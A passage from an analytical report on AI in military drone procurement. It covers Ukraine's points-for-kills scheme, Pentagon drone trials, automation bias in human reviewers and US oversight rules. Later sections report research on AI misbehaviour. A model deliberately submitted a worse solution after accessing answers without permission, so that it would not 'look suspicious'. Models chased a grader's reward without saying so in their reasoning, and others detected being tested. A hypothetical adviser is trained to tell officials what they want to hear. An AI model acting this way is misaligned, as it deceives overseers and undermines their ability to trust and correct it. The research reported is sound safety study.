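The scheme has grown quickly. By October 2025, units had ordered about $96 million of equipment with points. The total for the market's first year, which ended in August 2026, was $1 billion, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Troops have placed $1 billion in orders in the first year*. By November, units had ordered over $2 billion from a store with 1,800 items, according to Mukhina's (2026) *What do front-line units pick most*. The $2 billion probably includes orders that units paid for from their budgets, because orders made with points were growing too slowly to add a second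 billion by November. RBC-Ukraine's *За рік на Brave1 Market було продано дронів* put them at about 5 billion hryvnias a month, or a little over $100 million.

Most drones still reach the troops in other ways. DOT-Chain Defence carries one in five of the drones that Ukraine's procurement agency buys, according to *Fifteen months ago, Ukraine's online arms store for front-line units didn't exist* (Mukhina, 2026). But officials say in *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, that data from the points scheme also help them set requirements for central purchasing.

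### Where the machine learning is

The core of the scheme is a list of points, a list of prices and a person choosing from a catalogue. None of this requires machine learning, and anyone with both lists could work out what a unit can buy.

Learned models do have a peripheral role. DELTA carries more than 75,000 video streams a day, and an AI platform called Avengers detects enemy equipment in streams from the battlefield, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*. The ministry describes Avengers as a way of finding targets, not of judging whether a strike succeeded. People could plausibly do all the judging. At two videos per hit and a minute per video, reviewing 6,600 hits a day would take about 28 people working eight hours each.

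The market also sells 46 AI products, including modules that recognise targets or steer a drone through its final approach, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Smart weapons*. Units can earn points for using drones with AI guidance. Officials also say that verified strike data help train AI models, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026). Footage of strikes may therefore help train the guidance in later drones, and units using those drones could earn points and produce more footage.

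### Raising the price of a soldier

When the scheme began, a unit earned two points for killing a Russian soldier. The government raised this to six in October 2024 and 12 in May 2025, according to Barker. A senior commander said in June 2025 that a basic attack drone cost 1.3 points and a "Vampire", which carries up to 33 pounds of explosives, cost 43. At those prices, the increases let a unit buy far more for each kill.

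| Points for killing a soldier | Basic drones that one kill buys | Kills needed for one Vampire |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (August 2024) | 1 | 22 |
| 6 (October 2024) | 4 | 8 |
| 12 (May 2025) | 9 | 4 |

Hrytseniuk said the shift was a response to changes on the battlefield. Russia had pulled its vehicles back from the front because drones destroyed them so quickly, and was sending small groups of infantry forward instead.

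Units did hit more soldiers. Drone teams in the scheme killed or wounded 18,000 in September 2025, and The Guardian reported that Russian casualties that month were double those of the previous October, partly because of the higher reward. It's hard to say how much the reward contributed, because the number of participating drone units had jumped from 95 in August to 400, and Russia was exposing more infantry anyway. The Washington Post dates the doubling of the reward to the autumn, which would be too late to explain most of September's casualties.

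In May 2025 a brigade called the Birds of the Magyar hit about 6,500 targets, including 2,221 soldiers, and earned more than 25,000 points, which it exchanged for 600 Vampires. If the new values applied all month, most of those points came from hitting soldiers.

Manufacturers have responded to the market as a whole. The catalogue grew from just over 100 products in November 2025 to more than 1,100 the following August, and TechRadar's *Ukraine just launched a shocking system letting soldiers custom-order strike drones* reported that units could now order drones built to their own specifications. But this growth can't be attributed to the points awarded for a soldier. The effect of points may become easier to test, because the ministry plans to vary them with the range of the hit, to cut off Russian supplies and destroy drone crews (hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get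 E-points for enemy damage*). If orders for longer-range drones jump soon afterwards, the new points will be the likely reason.

The cabinet can steer purchases in this way without knowing why a regiment near Kharkiv chose thermal cameras over bigger warheads, just as a government can reduce driving by raising fuel tax without knowing why any particular person left the car at home. Ministers couldn't explain most individual purchases, but they can change the points when they see a pattern they dislike.

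However, they also have to know which pattern they want, and they can't learn that from the points. Michael Kofman, a military analyst, told The Washington Post that "just killing Russian infantry" won't be enough to win the war. He thought Ukraine also needed to expand its strikes deeper behind the front.

### Faster deliveries, but no points for rafts

The best evidence of benefit is faster delivery. Forces News reported that delivery times had fallen from several months to around a week, although some commanders complained in 2025 that their drones arrived too slowly. Units can also choose equipment for their own part of the front, which a central office would struggle to do for more than 400 units.

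Better battlefield results are harder to attribute to the scheme. Confirmed drone strikes rose from 105,798 in January 2026 to 200,218 in June, but a larger supply of drones from any source could have caused the increase. By April about 95 percent of Ukraine's drone units had joined the scheme, which left few units outside it for comparison.

The points system doesn't cover every target. A pilot who goes by the name Red told Barker that his team had been queuing to hit an armoured vehicle when another team got there first. Red's team burned the log raft the vehicle was towing, which soldiers use to cross rivers. "But unfortunately, no points for rafts," he said. The team burned the raft anyway, which suggests that pilots don't only chase points.

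Units have also argued about whose hit it was. In December 2024 one brigade claimed more destroyed targets than Ukraine's most successful drone units, and others fighting nearby questioned the verification, according to *Destruction rating*, an article on the Ukrainian news site Censor.net. Their local knowledge was a useful check that a reviewer in Kyiv wouldn't have had. (A story about soldiers buying fake strike videos to earn points is Russian propaganda, as Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda spreads AI-generated fake investigation* explains.)

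In *Gamified War in Ukraine*, Al-Majdalani (2026) warns that units may prefer high-scoring targets of little tactical value, or send several drones at a target that one could destroy. This is plausible. Red described "a line of drones" waiting for any vehicle that appeared, though vehicles have become so rare that this could happen without points. Al-Majdalani argues mostly from how incentives work and doesn't measure how many drones units waste.

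Another critic told Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister who helped devise the scheme, that it was like football in the yard, where whoever gets the ball runs at the goal without thinking of passing (dev.ua's *It reminds me of football in the yard*). The scheme now gives units some reward for working together. If a reconnaissance team marks a target on a map and another unit's drone hits it, the reconnaissance team gets points too. The ministry has also added supply runs, evacuation of the wounded, snipers and some air defence. As of January 2026, the scheme did not yet include the infantry who hold the front line, although some infantry units had set up drone teams to earn equipment, according to dev.ua's *The Ministry of Defense will expand the "E-points" program*.

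Fedorov called the scheme "a self-reinforcing cycle", because units that kill more infantry get more drones to kill infantry with. Favouring the top units makes sense if they are more skilled, but some may just be fighting where there are more targets. dev.ua's *With the weight of ePoints* reported that Vitaliy Deynega, founder of a large charity that equips the army, compared the points to a "financial pyramid" and said they were no way to judge units. Equipment bought with points comes on top of ordinary supplies, so a unit in a quiet area still gets drones, which partly answers these concerns.

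Commanders say they don't let points override orders. Yuriy Fedorenko, whose Achilles regiment ranks among the top ten, said that his pilots sometimes have to destroy low-scoring targets because the battle requires it. Another commander said the competition stops as soon as the Russians attack. Both accounts are believable, but commanders of successful units have little reason to complain about the scheme. *Combat commanders argue over why the front is faltering* (Gusiev) describes a public dispute over priorities early in 2026. Ryan O'Leary, an American who had commanded a Ukrainian company, argued that Ukraine was fixated on enemy infantry and losing "depth", while Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, blamed a lack of resources. If O'Leary was right, raising the points for hitting enemy soldiers may have made the problem worse.

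### The Pentagon's drone trials

The US Drone Dominance Program also bases its orders on results, but from trials rather than combat. West (2026), the director of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), told the Senate that the programme would hold four competitions and buy over 200,000 drones by January 2028. These are mostly cheap attack drones that crash into their targets.

In the first trial, or "Gauntlet", in February and March 2026, military operators got two hours of training on each drone, then attacked fixed targets up to 6.6 miles away in the open or 1.2 miles away in a cluttered urban setting. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1* reports that organisers combined these results with the operators' opinions and an estimate of how many drones each company could make into a score out of 100. The top 11 companies qualified for orders. The Pentagon planned to spend about $150 million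 on 30,000 drones, or $5,000 each.

About 60 operators took part. Their answers to one question, "Would you take this drone to battle?", correlated with all the other measurements, according to Autonomy Global's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*. This suggests that soldiers can judge a drone fairly well without knowing anything about its design. But someone with two hours' training will tend to prefer a drone that is easy to fly, even if an experienced pilot could do more with a harder one.

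The first trial used stationary targets, and the organisers left GPS denial and jamming for the second round (DroneXL, 2026). The officials in charge called the ranking "a snapshot" and said it was not a statement about the best drones in America (DefenseScoop, 2026). Production capacity counted towards the score, but Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, found that the winners were delivering late because they couldn't get parts.

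The organisers changed the second trial because industry had complained about the first. They promised operators more training and accepted that different jobs need drones of different sizes (Inside Unmanned Systems, *Gauntlet Phase II*). Operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 models, about 80 per model, according to Harper (2026), *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. All 11 models in the long-distance test reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24 percent had managed 10 kilometres in the first trial. Swarm Defense Technologies and XTEND Reality, which had received no orders in March, made the rankings in September. They may have improved their drones, or the new missions may have suited them better.

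An American trial allows a fairer comparison than Ukraine's combat data, because every drone attempts the same tasks. In Ukraine, a mediocre drone could look excellent because the best pilots happened to buy it. But a trial has no enemy who adapts. Russian troops changed how they moved once Ukrainian drones became good at hitting vehicles, so officials soon saw that their points were out of date.

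### People can still see what the points miss

Both governments have repeatedly patched their measures, as people do in Christiano's story. So far the patches have worked reasonably well because people notice the problems for themselves. A pilot can watch a raft burn and know that it mattered, however many points it earns. A brigade can dispute its neighbour's claims because it was fighting in the same place.

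That would be harder if the ministry used AI to confirm hits, which could become tempting as the number of videos grows. A model trained on earlier strike footage might then award points to drones whose guidance systems were trained on the same footage, and both could mistake a decoy for a tank. People would have to keep watching some of the videos to catch such mistakes.

Al-Majdalani argues that governments should debate any change to the points as a strategic decision. Ukraine has an obvious reason to keep the point values secret from Russia, but secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to argue that the values are wrong. The Pentagon publishes its scoring method, so a losing company can at least dispute what the trial measured.

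Managing by results suits small drones unusually well because units use them up quickly and learn within days whether they work. A country buying missile defences for a war that may never happen has no such regular results to judge them by.

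## Can officials tell when a machine's advice is wrong?

Ukrainian units learn within days whether a drone works, but an official who has to approve a machine's recommendation within hours has no results to check it against yet, only the recommendation and any reasons given for it.

Officials can trust a machine too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice that is better than one's own judgement. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that look for software flaws, divides the results of automation bias into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

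### Friend or enemy?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, showed 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft for a few seconds and asked whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then gave participants advice, randomly right or wrong, that supposedly came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answers.

People with a middling background in AI changed their answers most often after getting AI advice. The researchers estimated that this group would switch 25 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for people with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. They concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But they counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so 25 percent isn't an error rate. The survey also included few experts, since only 25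 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, and it dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. This time they counted mistakes, but only in the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice.

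The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds and the civilians in 9 percent. These figures understate how readily people followed wrong advice, because the AI gave it in only about half the rounds. Looking only at the rounds with wrong advice and adjusting for differences such as age, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent.

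This is encouraging, but it's hard to know what made the cadets better. They got 77 percent of the practice pictures right, while the civilians got 52 percent, barely better than chance. Someone who can recognise the aircraft doesn't need the advice. The cadets still did better after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they had also lived through three more years of public experience with AI, and all of them had volunteered.

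The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which would make aversion a much bigger problem than automation bias. That figure is probably too high, because Kahn and colleagues seem to have included rounds in which people had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. They counted 1,592 rounds, close to the total of about 1,560 expected if 702 people each play five easy rounds and get an AI adviser in four rounds out of nine.

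The cadets, unlike most of the civilians, responded to how the adviser's testing was described. They switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when told it had "undergone extensive testing", and in 4.6 percent when told it was still in testing. In the experiment, the description had no connection to whether the advice was right. It makes sense to trust a tested system more, but any company selling software to the Army can claim that its product has been extensively tested.

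### Doctors with a bad adviser

Some of the most worrying evidence comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. Each sorted 50 mammograms into standard categories, with a suggestion for each one from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

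| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half the scans right when the suggestion was wrong. Categorising a mammogram takes some judgement, a bit like deciding whether a proposal is "Good" or "Outstanding", so it is closer to an evaluation board's work than spotting aircraft is. But the researchers invented the suggestions and made them wrong unusually often, so the figures don't predict how often doctors would err with a real product.

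*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another experiment, in which good advice helped 223 health professionals a great deal but bad advice left them less accurate than they had been without any advice. The review also reports that junior staff and non-specialists agree with wrong answers more often.

Other studies are more reassuring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. In those four, experts did tasks that fitted their jobs. In many of the others, online workers judged things they knew and cared little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. People paid by the task have a reason to accept advice without checking it. But Dratsch's radiologists showed the bias even in familiar work, so expertise reduces the problem without removing it.

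*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which some doctors had a chatbot's assessments and others worked without them. A classification program could hardly tell the two groups' notes apart. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, which should have made the notes look different. The result doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught a serious mistake. They could also question the patient, whereas an official reading a proposal often has only the document.

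Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided physicians. A procurement office that trained its staff to distrust every recommendation might therefore make worse purchases, if its model were as good at judging drones as this one was at diagnosis.

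The people who know least about a subject may gain the most from a machine's advice and lose the most when it is wrong. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. When the model gave biased answers, most of the benefit disappeared, and having the model reason for longer didn't restore it. A junior procurement official using a chatbot is probably in a similar position.

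### Contracting staff rate ChatGPT

There is little direct evidence about people who buy for the military. *Assessing DoD Confidence and Bias in AI/LLM Authored Evaluation Factors* (2023) is a Naval Postgraduate School thesis by two Air Force contracting officers, Hedgepeth and Tagatac. They asked acquisition professionals to rate evaluation factors, the part of a solicitation that tells bidders how the government will judge them. A person had written one version and ChatGPT another. Hedgepeth and Tagatac then told some participants that the author was human and others that it was an AI, and asked for their ratings again.

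Participants had less confidence in ChatGPT's version and showed a slight aversion, strongest among older participants, to work they believed was an AI's. People who worry about automation bias would expect the opposite, but the survey is too small to settle much. Thirteen people were told the work was a human's and 11 were told it was an AI's. With groups that small, a standard statistical test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. Hedgepeth and Tagatac also ran the survey at two institutions, got significantly different results, and relied on the results from only one.

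The human's version is also longer, taking up about twelve pages of the thesis compared with about six for ChatGPT's, so people may have trusted it more because it looked more thorough. The survey measured confidence, not whether anyone could find a mistake, and an official who dislikes AI-written text on principle can still fail to notice that a clause is missing.

Attitudes have probably also changed since 2023, because the Pentagon now gives its workforce chatbots. Roe and Turnipseed (2026), in *Keeping Humans in Command*, worry that companies will use AI to write proposals and the government will use AI to evaluate them, while the acquisition workforce shrinks. They quote an observation that the human in the loop "is reviewing something created instantly". They argue this without experimental evidence, but the pressure they describe is real, because an office that has lost a third of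 its staff can't review every draft as carefully as it used to.

### Twenty people instead of 2,000

Soldiers who choose targets with AI review a machine's advice under much greater pressure. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, which searches images and other data for possible targets, to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Corps did this with 20 people, while the 2003 cell needed over 2,000 support staff. During the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly gave American commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days to get.

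If the two cells handled similar numbers of targets, each person in the newer one was responsible for about 100 times as many. Software took over a lot of the searching and copying, so each target did not necessarily get a hundredth of the attention. Outsiders can't judge the quality of review from the published figures, which don't include how long a person looked at each target or how often they rejected one.

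Kahn and colleagues think, based on later reporting, that the widely repeated early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that suggested targets in Gaza, were probably wrong to say that operators had only seconds to decide. They also think that the way Israel used the system reflected how much uncertainty its commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, a more careful operator might not have changed much, because somebody else had already made the important choice by setting a threshold. The Defense Logistics Agency's automated buying system also relied on a preset threshold, using a single percentage to determine which prices were acceptable.

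Accidents have come from both too much and too little trust in automated systems. In 2003, two accidents with Patriot missiles killed three people. Automated identification errors contributed to them, and Horowitz and Kahn also blame the crews' habit of leaving the system on its automatic settings. Kahn and colleagues write that in 1988 the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

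### More time, but more pages

Purchasing officials usually have days or weeks to decide, while a targeting cell has minutes. The evidence is mixed on whether more time reduces automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, reports that some earlier experiments found people relied on automation more when they were rushed, while others found they relied on it less.

The effort of checking seems to matter more consistently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI. They were less likely to fix its mistakes when a correction took extra work or when they viewed AI favourably.

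Purchasing involves a lot of this work. Suppose a tool lists 60 strengths and weaknesses for each of three proposals, and an evaluator needs five minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 15 hours and uncover only errors of commission. To find strengths the tool left out, the evaluator would also have to read the proposals. Omissions may be the mistakes that matter most to a losing bidder, but the best military study, by Kahn and colleagues, couldn't measure them because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice.

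A more accurate tool can also make people less careful. Lyell and Coiera, in a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose one tool gets 10 percent of its findings wrong and wary evaluators catch four-fifths of the errors, so 2 percent of the findings are wrong and go unnoticed. If a better tool gets only 2 percent wrong, but evaluators have relaxed and catch just a fifth of the errors, 1.6 percent still go unnoticed. Cutting the tool's errors by 80 percent would then reduce the unnoticed errors by only 20 percent.

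Relaxed evaluators may also be slow to notice if a tool gets worse. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) warns that models advising commanders may drift in ways that operators can't detect, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. A model that predicts late deliveries could drift in the same way if suppliers changed and its training data wasn't updated.

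One remedy with some experimental support is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance, and *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* found that it helped trainee teachers resist bad suggestions. An evaluation board would have to read each proposal and write down its own findings before opening the tool's list. This seems well worth doing for a large contract, but it gives up most of the time the tool was supposed to save.

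### Reasons written before and after the answer

Officials could also ask the machine to explain its advice, but this may not help. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking an answer easier than doing the task alone, but could otherwise increase it. For example, a page number lets an evaluator check the source, whereas a confident paragraph about "proven reliability" adds reading without giving the evaluator anything to check.

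A model's explanation may be convincing without giving the real reason for its recommendation. For example, everything it writes about a drone's radio might be true, even if the radio had no effect on the recommendation.

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model generates each word based on the words before it, so this reasoning can affect the answer, unlike a justification written afterwards. But the model also does a lot of computation that never appears as words, and the written reasoning can leave out whatever determined the answer.

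Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning is complete by changing one detail of a task. If the change alters the model's answer but the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning is incomplete. *Monitoring Monitorability* used this kind of test, among others, and found that leading models' reasoning was generally, but not perfectly, informative. Reading the reasoning exposed misbehaviour better than watching the models' actions alone. Longer reasoning was usually more revealing, and follow-up questions also helped. It is therefore worth asking a model to explain its advice, though the explanation may be incomplete or inaccurate.

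The reasoning that models write down may be becoming weaker evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several AI organisations, warned that this evidence could be fragile. In December 2026 Lindsey, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Lindsey also noted OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An official who uses a newer model may therefore get better recommendations but be less able to see how the model reached them.

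### Models that learn to please the grader

The reasons a model gives are especially doubtful if training has taught it to seek high scores. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this tendency, which they call reward-seeking, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to measure because a model that does whatever scores well behaves the same as one that does what its developers want, as long as the scoring is right.

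The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, therefore gave models false beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents in which the automatic grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. They then gave both copies a coding task in which the model could either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the task.

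In early trials, a model that learned only one authority's preferences tended to generalise them to the other authorities. If its behaviour then changed, the researchers could not tell whose preferences it was following, so they had to set the grader's preferences against those of another authority.

The team tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training.

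| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By late in training, the model's honesty depended heavily on which answers it predicted would score well. The same trend appeared on average across 14 coding tests of harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use, though its strength varied. A different model, trained to cheat on tests, responded more than twice as strongly to the grader's supposed preferences as the unmodified version did.

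The public did not use these versions of o3, and Højmark and colleagues studied coding, where a program does the scoring. We can only guess how far the result applies to a finished model whose "grader" is a colonel. But Højmark and colleagues give a good reason to take the possibility seriously. If the grader makes mistakes, a reward-seeking model will aim for what looks correct to the grader rather than what is correct.

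The models' written reasoning often revealed what they were trying to do. In one case from Anthropic's testing, a Claude Mythos model that had accessed the right answers without permission deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". But sometimes the written reasoning left out the model's aim. In tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, the o3 versions wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of runs but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 percent. So in at least 7 percent of runs, the model acted to please the grader without mentioning it.

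### What engineers can see inside

Engineers can also examine a model's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers, instead of relying on the model's own account. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe these numbers in English and another to reconstruct the numbers from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description has probably captured something about the model's internal activity.

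Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't write that it did. An overseer would want to know this. However, the training rewards only a good reconstruction and doesn't directly require the English to be true or even readable, so the researchers confirmed their main findings by other methods.

Nobody can yet list all the reasons behind a large model's answer. Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly towards a complete understanding of how such models operate. According to Lindsey, it now focuses on work likely to help safety within about 18 months, such as investigating incidents and detecting bad intentions that a model hasn't written down. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and other members of Google DeepMind's team, reports that their team had made a similar change a year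 earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

For a drone purchase, tools that examine a model's internals might reveal that the model represented what the official wanted to hear while producing its advice. They couldn't give the selection authority a dependable account of why the model recommended one airframe over another. They also require access that the company that owns the model may not allow.

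### An adviser trained on approval

Suppose the Army trains a language model to advise on buying drones, using 1,000 past competitions between suppliers. For each competition, the model writes a memo that recommends a supplier and justifies the choice. An official approves or rejects the memo, and training makes the model more likely to write memos like the approved ones.

Suppose also that in 900 of these competitions officials would approve the best supplier. In the other 100, the best supplier is a firm they haven't heard of, and they would approve only a familiar one. A model that always recommended the best supplier would get 900 approvals. A model that always recommended the supplier officials were going to like would get 1,000. Training therefore pushes towards predicting the officials' taste, although the two models would give the same advice nine times out of ten. (Ambitious staff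 officers have been known to learn the same lesson.)

Now the trained adviser compares an established drone maker with a newcomer whose drone is better. It recommends the established maker and writes six pages explaining why.

| What is wrong with the advice | What would expose it |
|---|---|
| The memo gives the established maker's flight time as 44 minutes, but the proposal says 41 | Looking up the page |
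| It adds up the cost of spare batteries incorrectly | A calculator |
| It criticises the newcomer's untried factory but ignores that the established maker is also moving to a new one | Reading the two proposals side by side |
| It leaves out the newcomer's better design for cold weather | Reading the newcomer's proposal without relying on the memo |
| It accurately repeats the established maker's claim that the video link resists jamming, but the claim is false | An independent jamming test |
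| It predicts punctual deliveries from a maker that has recently been late | Delivery records from other contracts |
| The adviser chose the established maker because officials like familiar names | Possibly nothing in either the memo or the proposals |

A careful reader with both proposals and enough time could catch the first four problems. TRAX found the false weakness in its evaluation in much the same way, by comparing the finding with its own proposal. This kind of comparison would not expose the problems with the jamming claim and the late deliveries, because there the memo agrees with the proposal. To catch those, someone has to bring in facts that neither the adviser nor the bidder supplied.

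Training on approval would also change which mistakes remain. Officials reject memos with wrong page references and bad sums, so the adviser would learn to stop making those errors. It could keep repeating a false claim about jamming, because officials wouldn't reject a memo for a flaw they can't see. After a few rounds of training, the memos would contain fewer visible errors, and officials would reasonably start to trust them more, even if the recommendations had not improved.

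The preference for familiar names is the hardest problem to find, because every sentence in the memo could be accurate. An engineer could swap the two companies' names and run the adviser again. If it then recommended the other drone, which now carried the familiar name, the official would know that the memo had left out the reason that mattered. This test could also fail, because some models in Højmark and colleagues' study detected that they were being tested and gave the answer they predicted the testers wanted.

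Later results might not expose the preference either. The established maker's drone could work well, and the platoons using it would report no problems. The Army would learn that the newcomer's drone was better only if it also bought a few of them and flew them.

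## What do current rules require of human overseers?

An official who approved the adviser's six-page memo without noticing that it favoured familiar names would probably have broken no rule. American rules on human judgement are strictest about the use of force and looser about choosing a supplier. Very few cover deciding what to build.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets by themselves once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets a person has selected. The public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers of both kinds to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

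Much depends on the word "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper that called it "a flexible term", whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of war and functions of the same weapon. A person can exercise judgement earlier, in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and nobody has to steer it or approve each shot. An officer who sends an autonomous drone to attack tanks in one valley for an hour could therefore comply, even if nobody sees the tanks before the drone hits them.

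Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive doesn't require this, though it may be how the Pentagon has behaved so far. The Congressional Research Service notes that US policy does not prohibit weapons that choose their own targets.

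Most new autonomous weapons need unusually senior approval. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve each weapon twice, once before formal development and once before fielding. The head of research joins them for the first approval and the head of acquisition for the second. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are several kinds of supervised weapon that defend bases, ships or vehicles. An office that claims an exemption is supposed to record why, so an investigator could later find out who decided that a drone was only semi-autonomous. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for "urgent military need", but the department must now notify Congress of any waiver.

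The directive also comes close to requiring explanations. Designers must use appropriate technology and data that the relevant staff can inspect, audit and explain. This is stronger than anything in the purchasing rules, but it concerns how the weapon works. The directive excludes autonomous systems that aren't weapons, which would include a program that designs a drone's wing or ranks drones for a buyer.

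Its testing rules may also conflict with the Pentagon's plans for drones. Testers must re-examine a weapon when it changes, and the Congressional Research Service gives machine learning as an example of such a change. Hegseth's July 2025 drone memo called for "nightly model retraining". A brigade that retrained its attack drones every night would have to retest them each time, or convince someone that the changes were too small to require it.

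The 2023 text may already be out of date. In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the policy every year. The deadline fell on 3 September, but no new version appears to be public. The law requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees of changes within 30 days, but this doesn't guarantee that anyone else will see them.

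Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran, objected to the "compressed" timetable. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he asked whether the Pentagon had properly analysed the risks to its own troops. He also worried that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause an accident and get American forces expelled from their host country.

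### What a weapons lawyer checks

Governments also review whether new weapons are legal. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires any member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires a lawyer to review a weapon before the Pentagon acquires it.

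In a legal review of a weapon, the lawyer asks, for example, whether soldiers can aim it at a military target and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. For a drone that picks its own targets, answering the first question requires evidence of how the drone behaves around civilians, so the review gives somebody a reason to collect it. But the lawyer can approve a warhead without knowing why a program gave it a particular shape, as long as its effects are lawful. That seems reasonable for a legal review, though it means a lawyer's approval is no evidence that anyone has understood the engineering.

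### An unarmed drone and an armed one

Directive 3000.09 would not apply to the Army's 2,000 reconnaissance drones, because they carry no weapons. In a hypothetical case, the Army also buys an attack drone that finds and hits its own targets, and the same program designed both airframes.

| | Reconnaissance drone | Autonomous attack drone |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before development | Ordinary acquisition officials | Three senior officials, unless the deputy secretary waives the review |
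| Legal review as a weapon | Probably not | Yes |
| Testing again after retraining | Depends on the programme | Yes |
| Technology that staff can explain | A general Pentagon principle for AI | The same principle, plus the directive |
| Reasons why the program chose this airframe | No specific rule apparent | No specific rule apparent |

The division makes sense if the main danger is that a drone will attack the wrong person. But pictures from an unarmed drone can determine where artillery fires, and software may choose the targets from those pictures.

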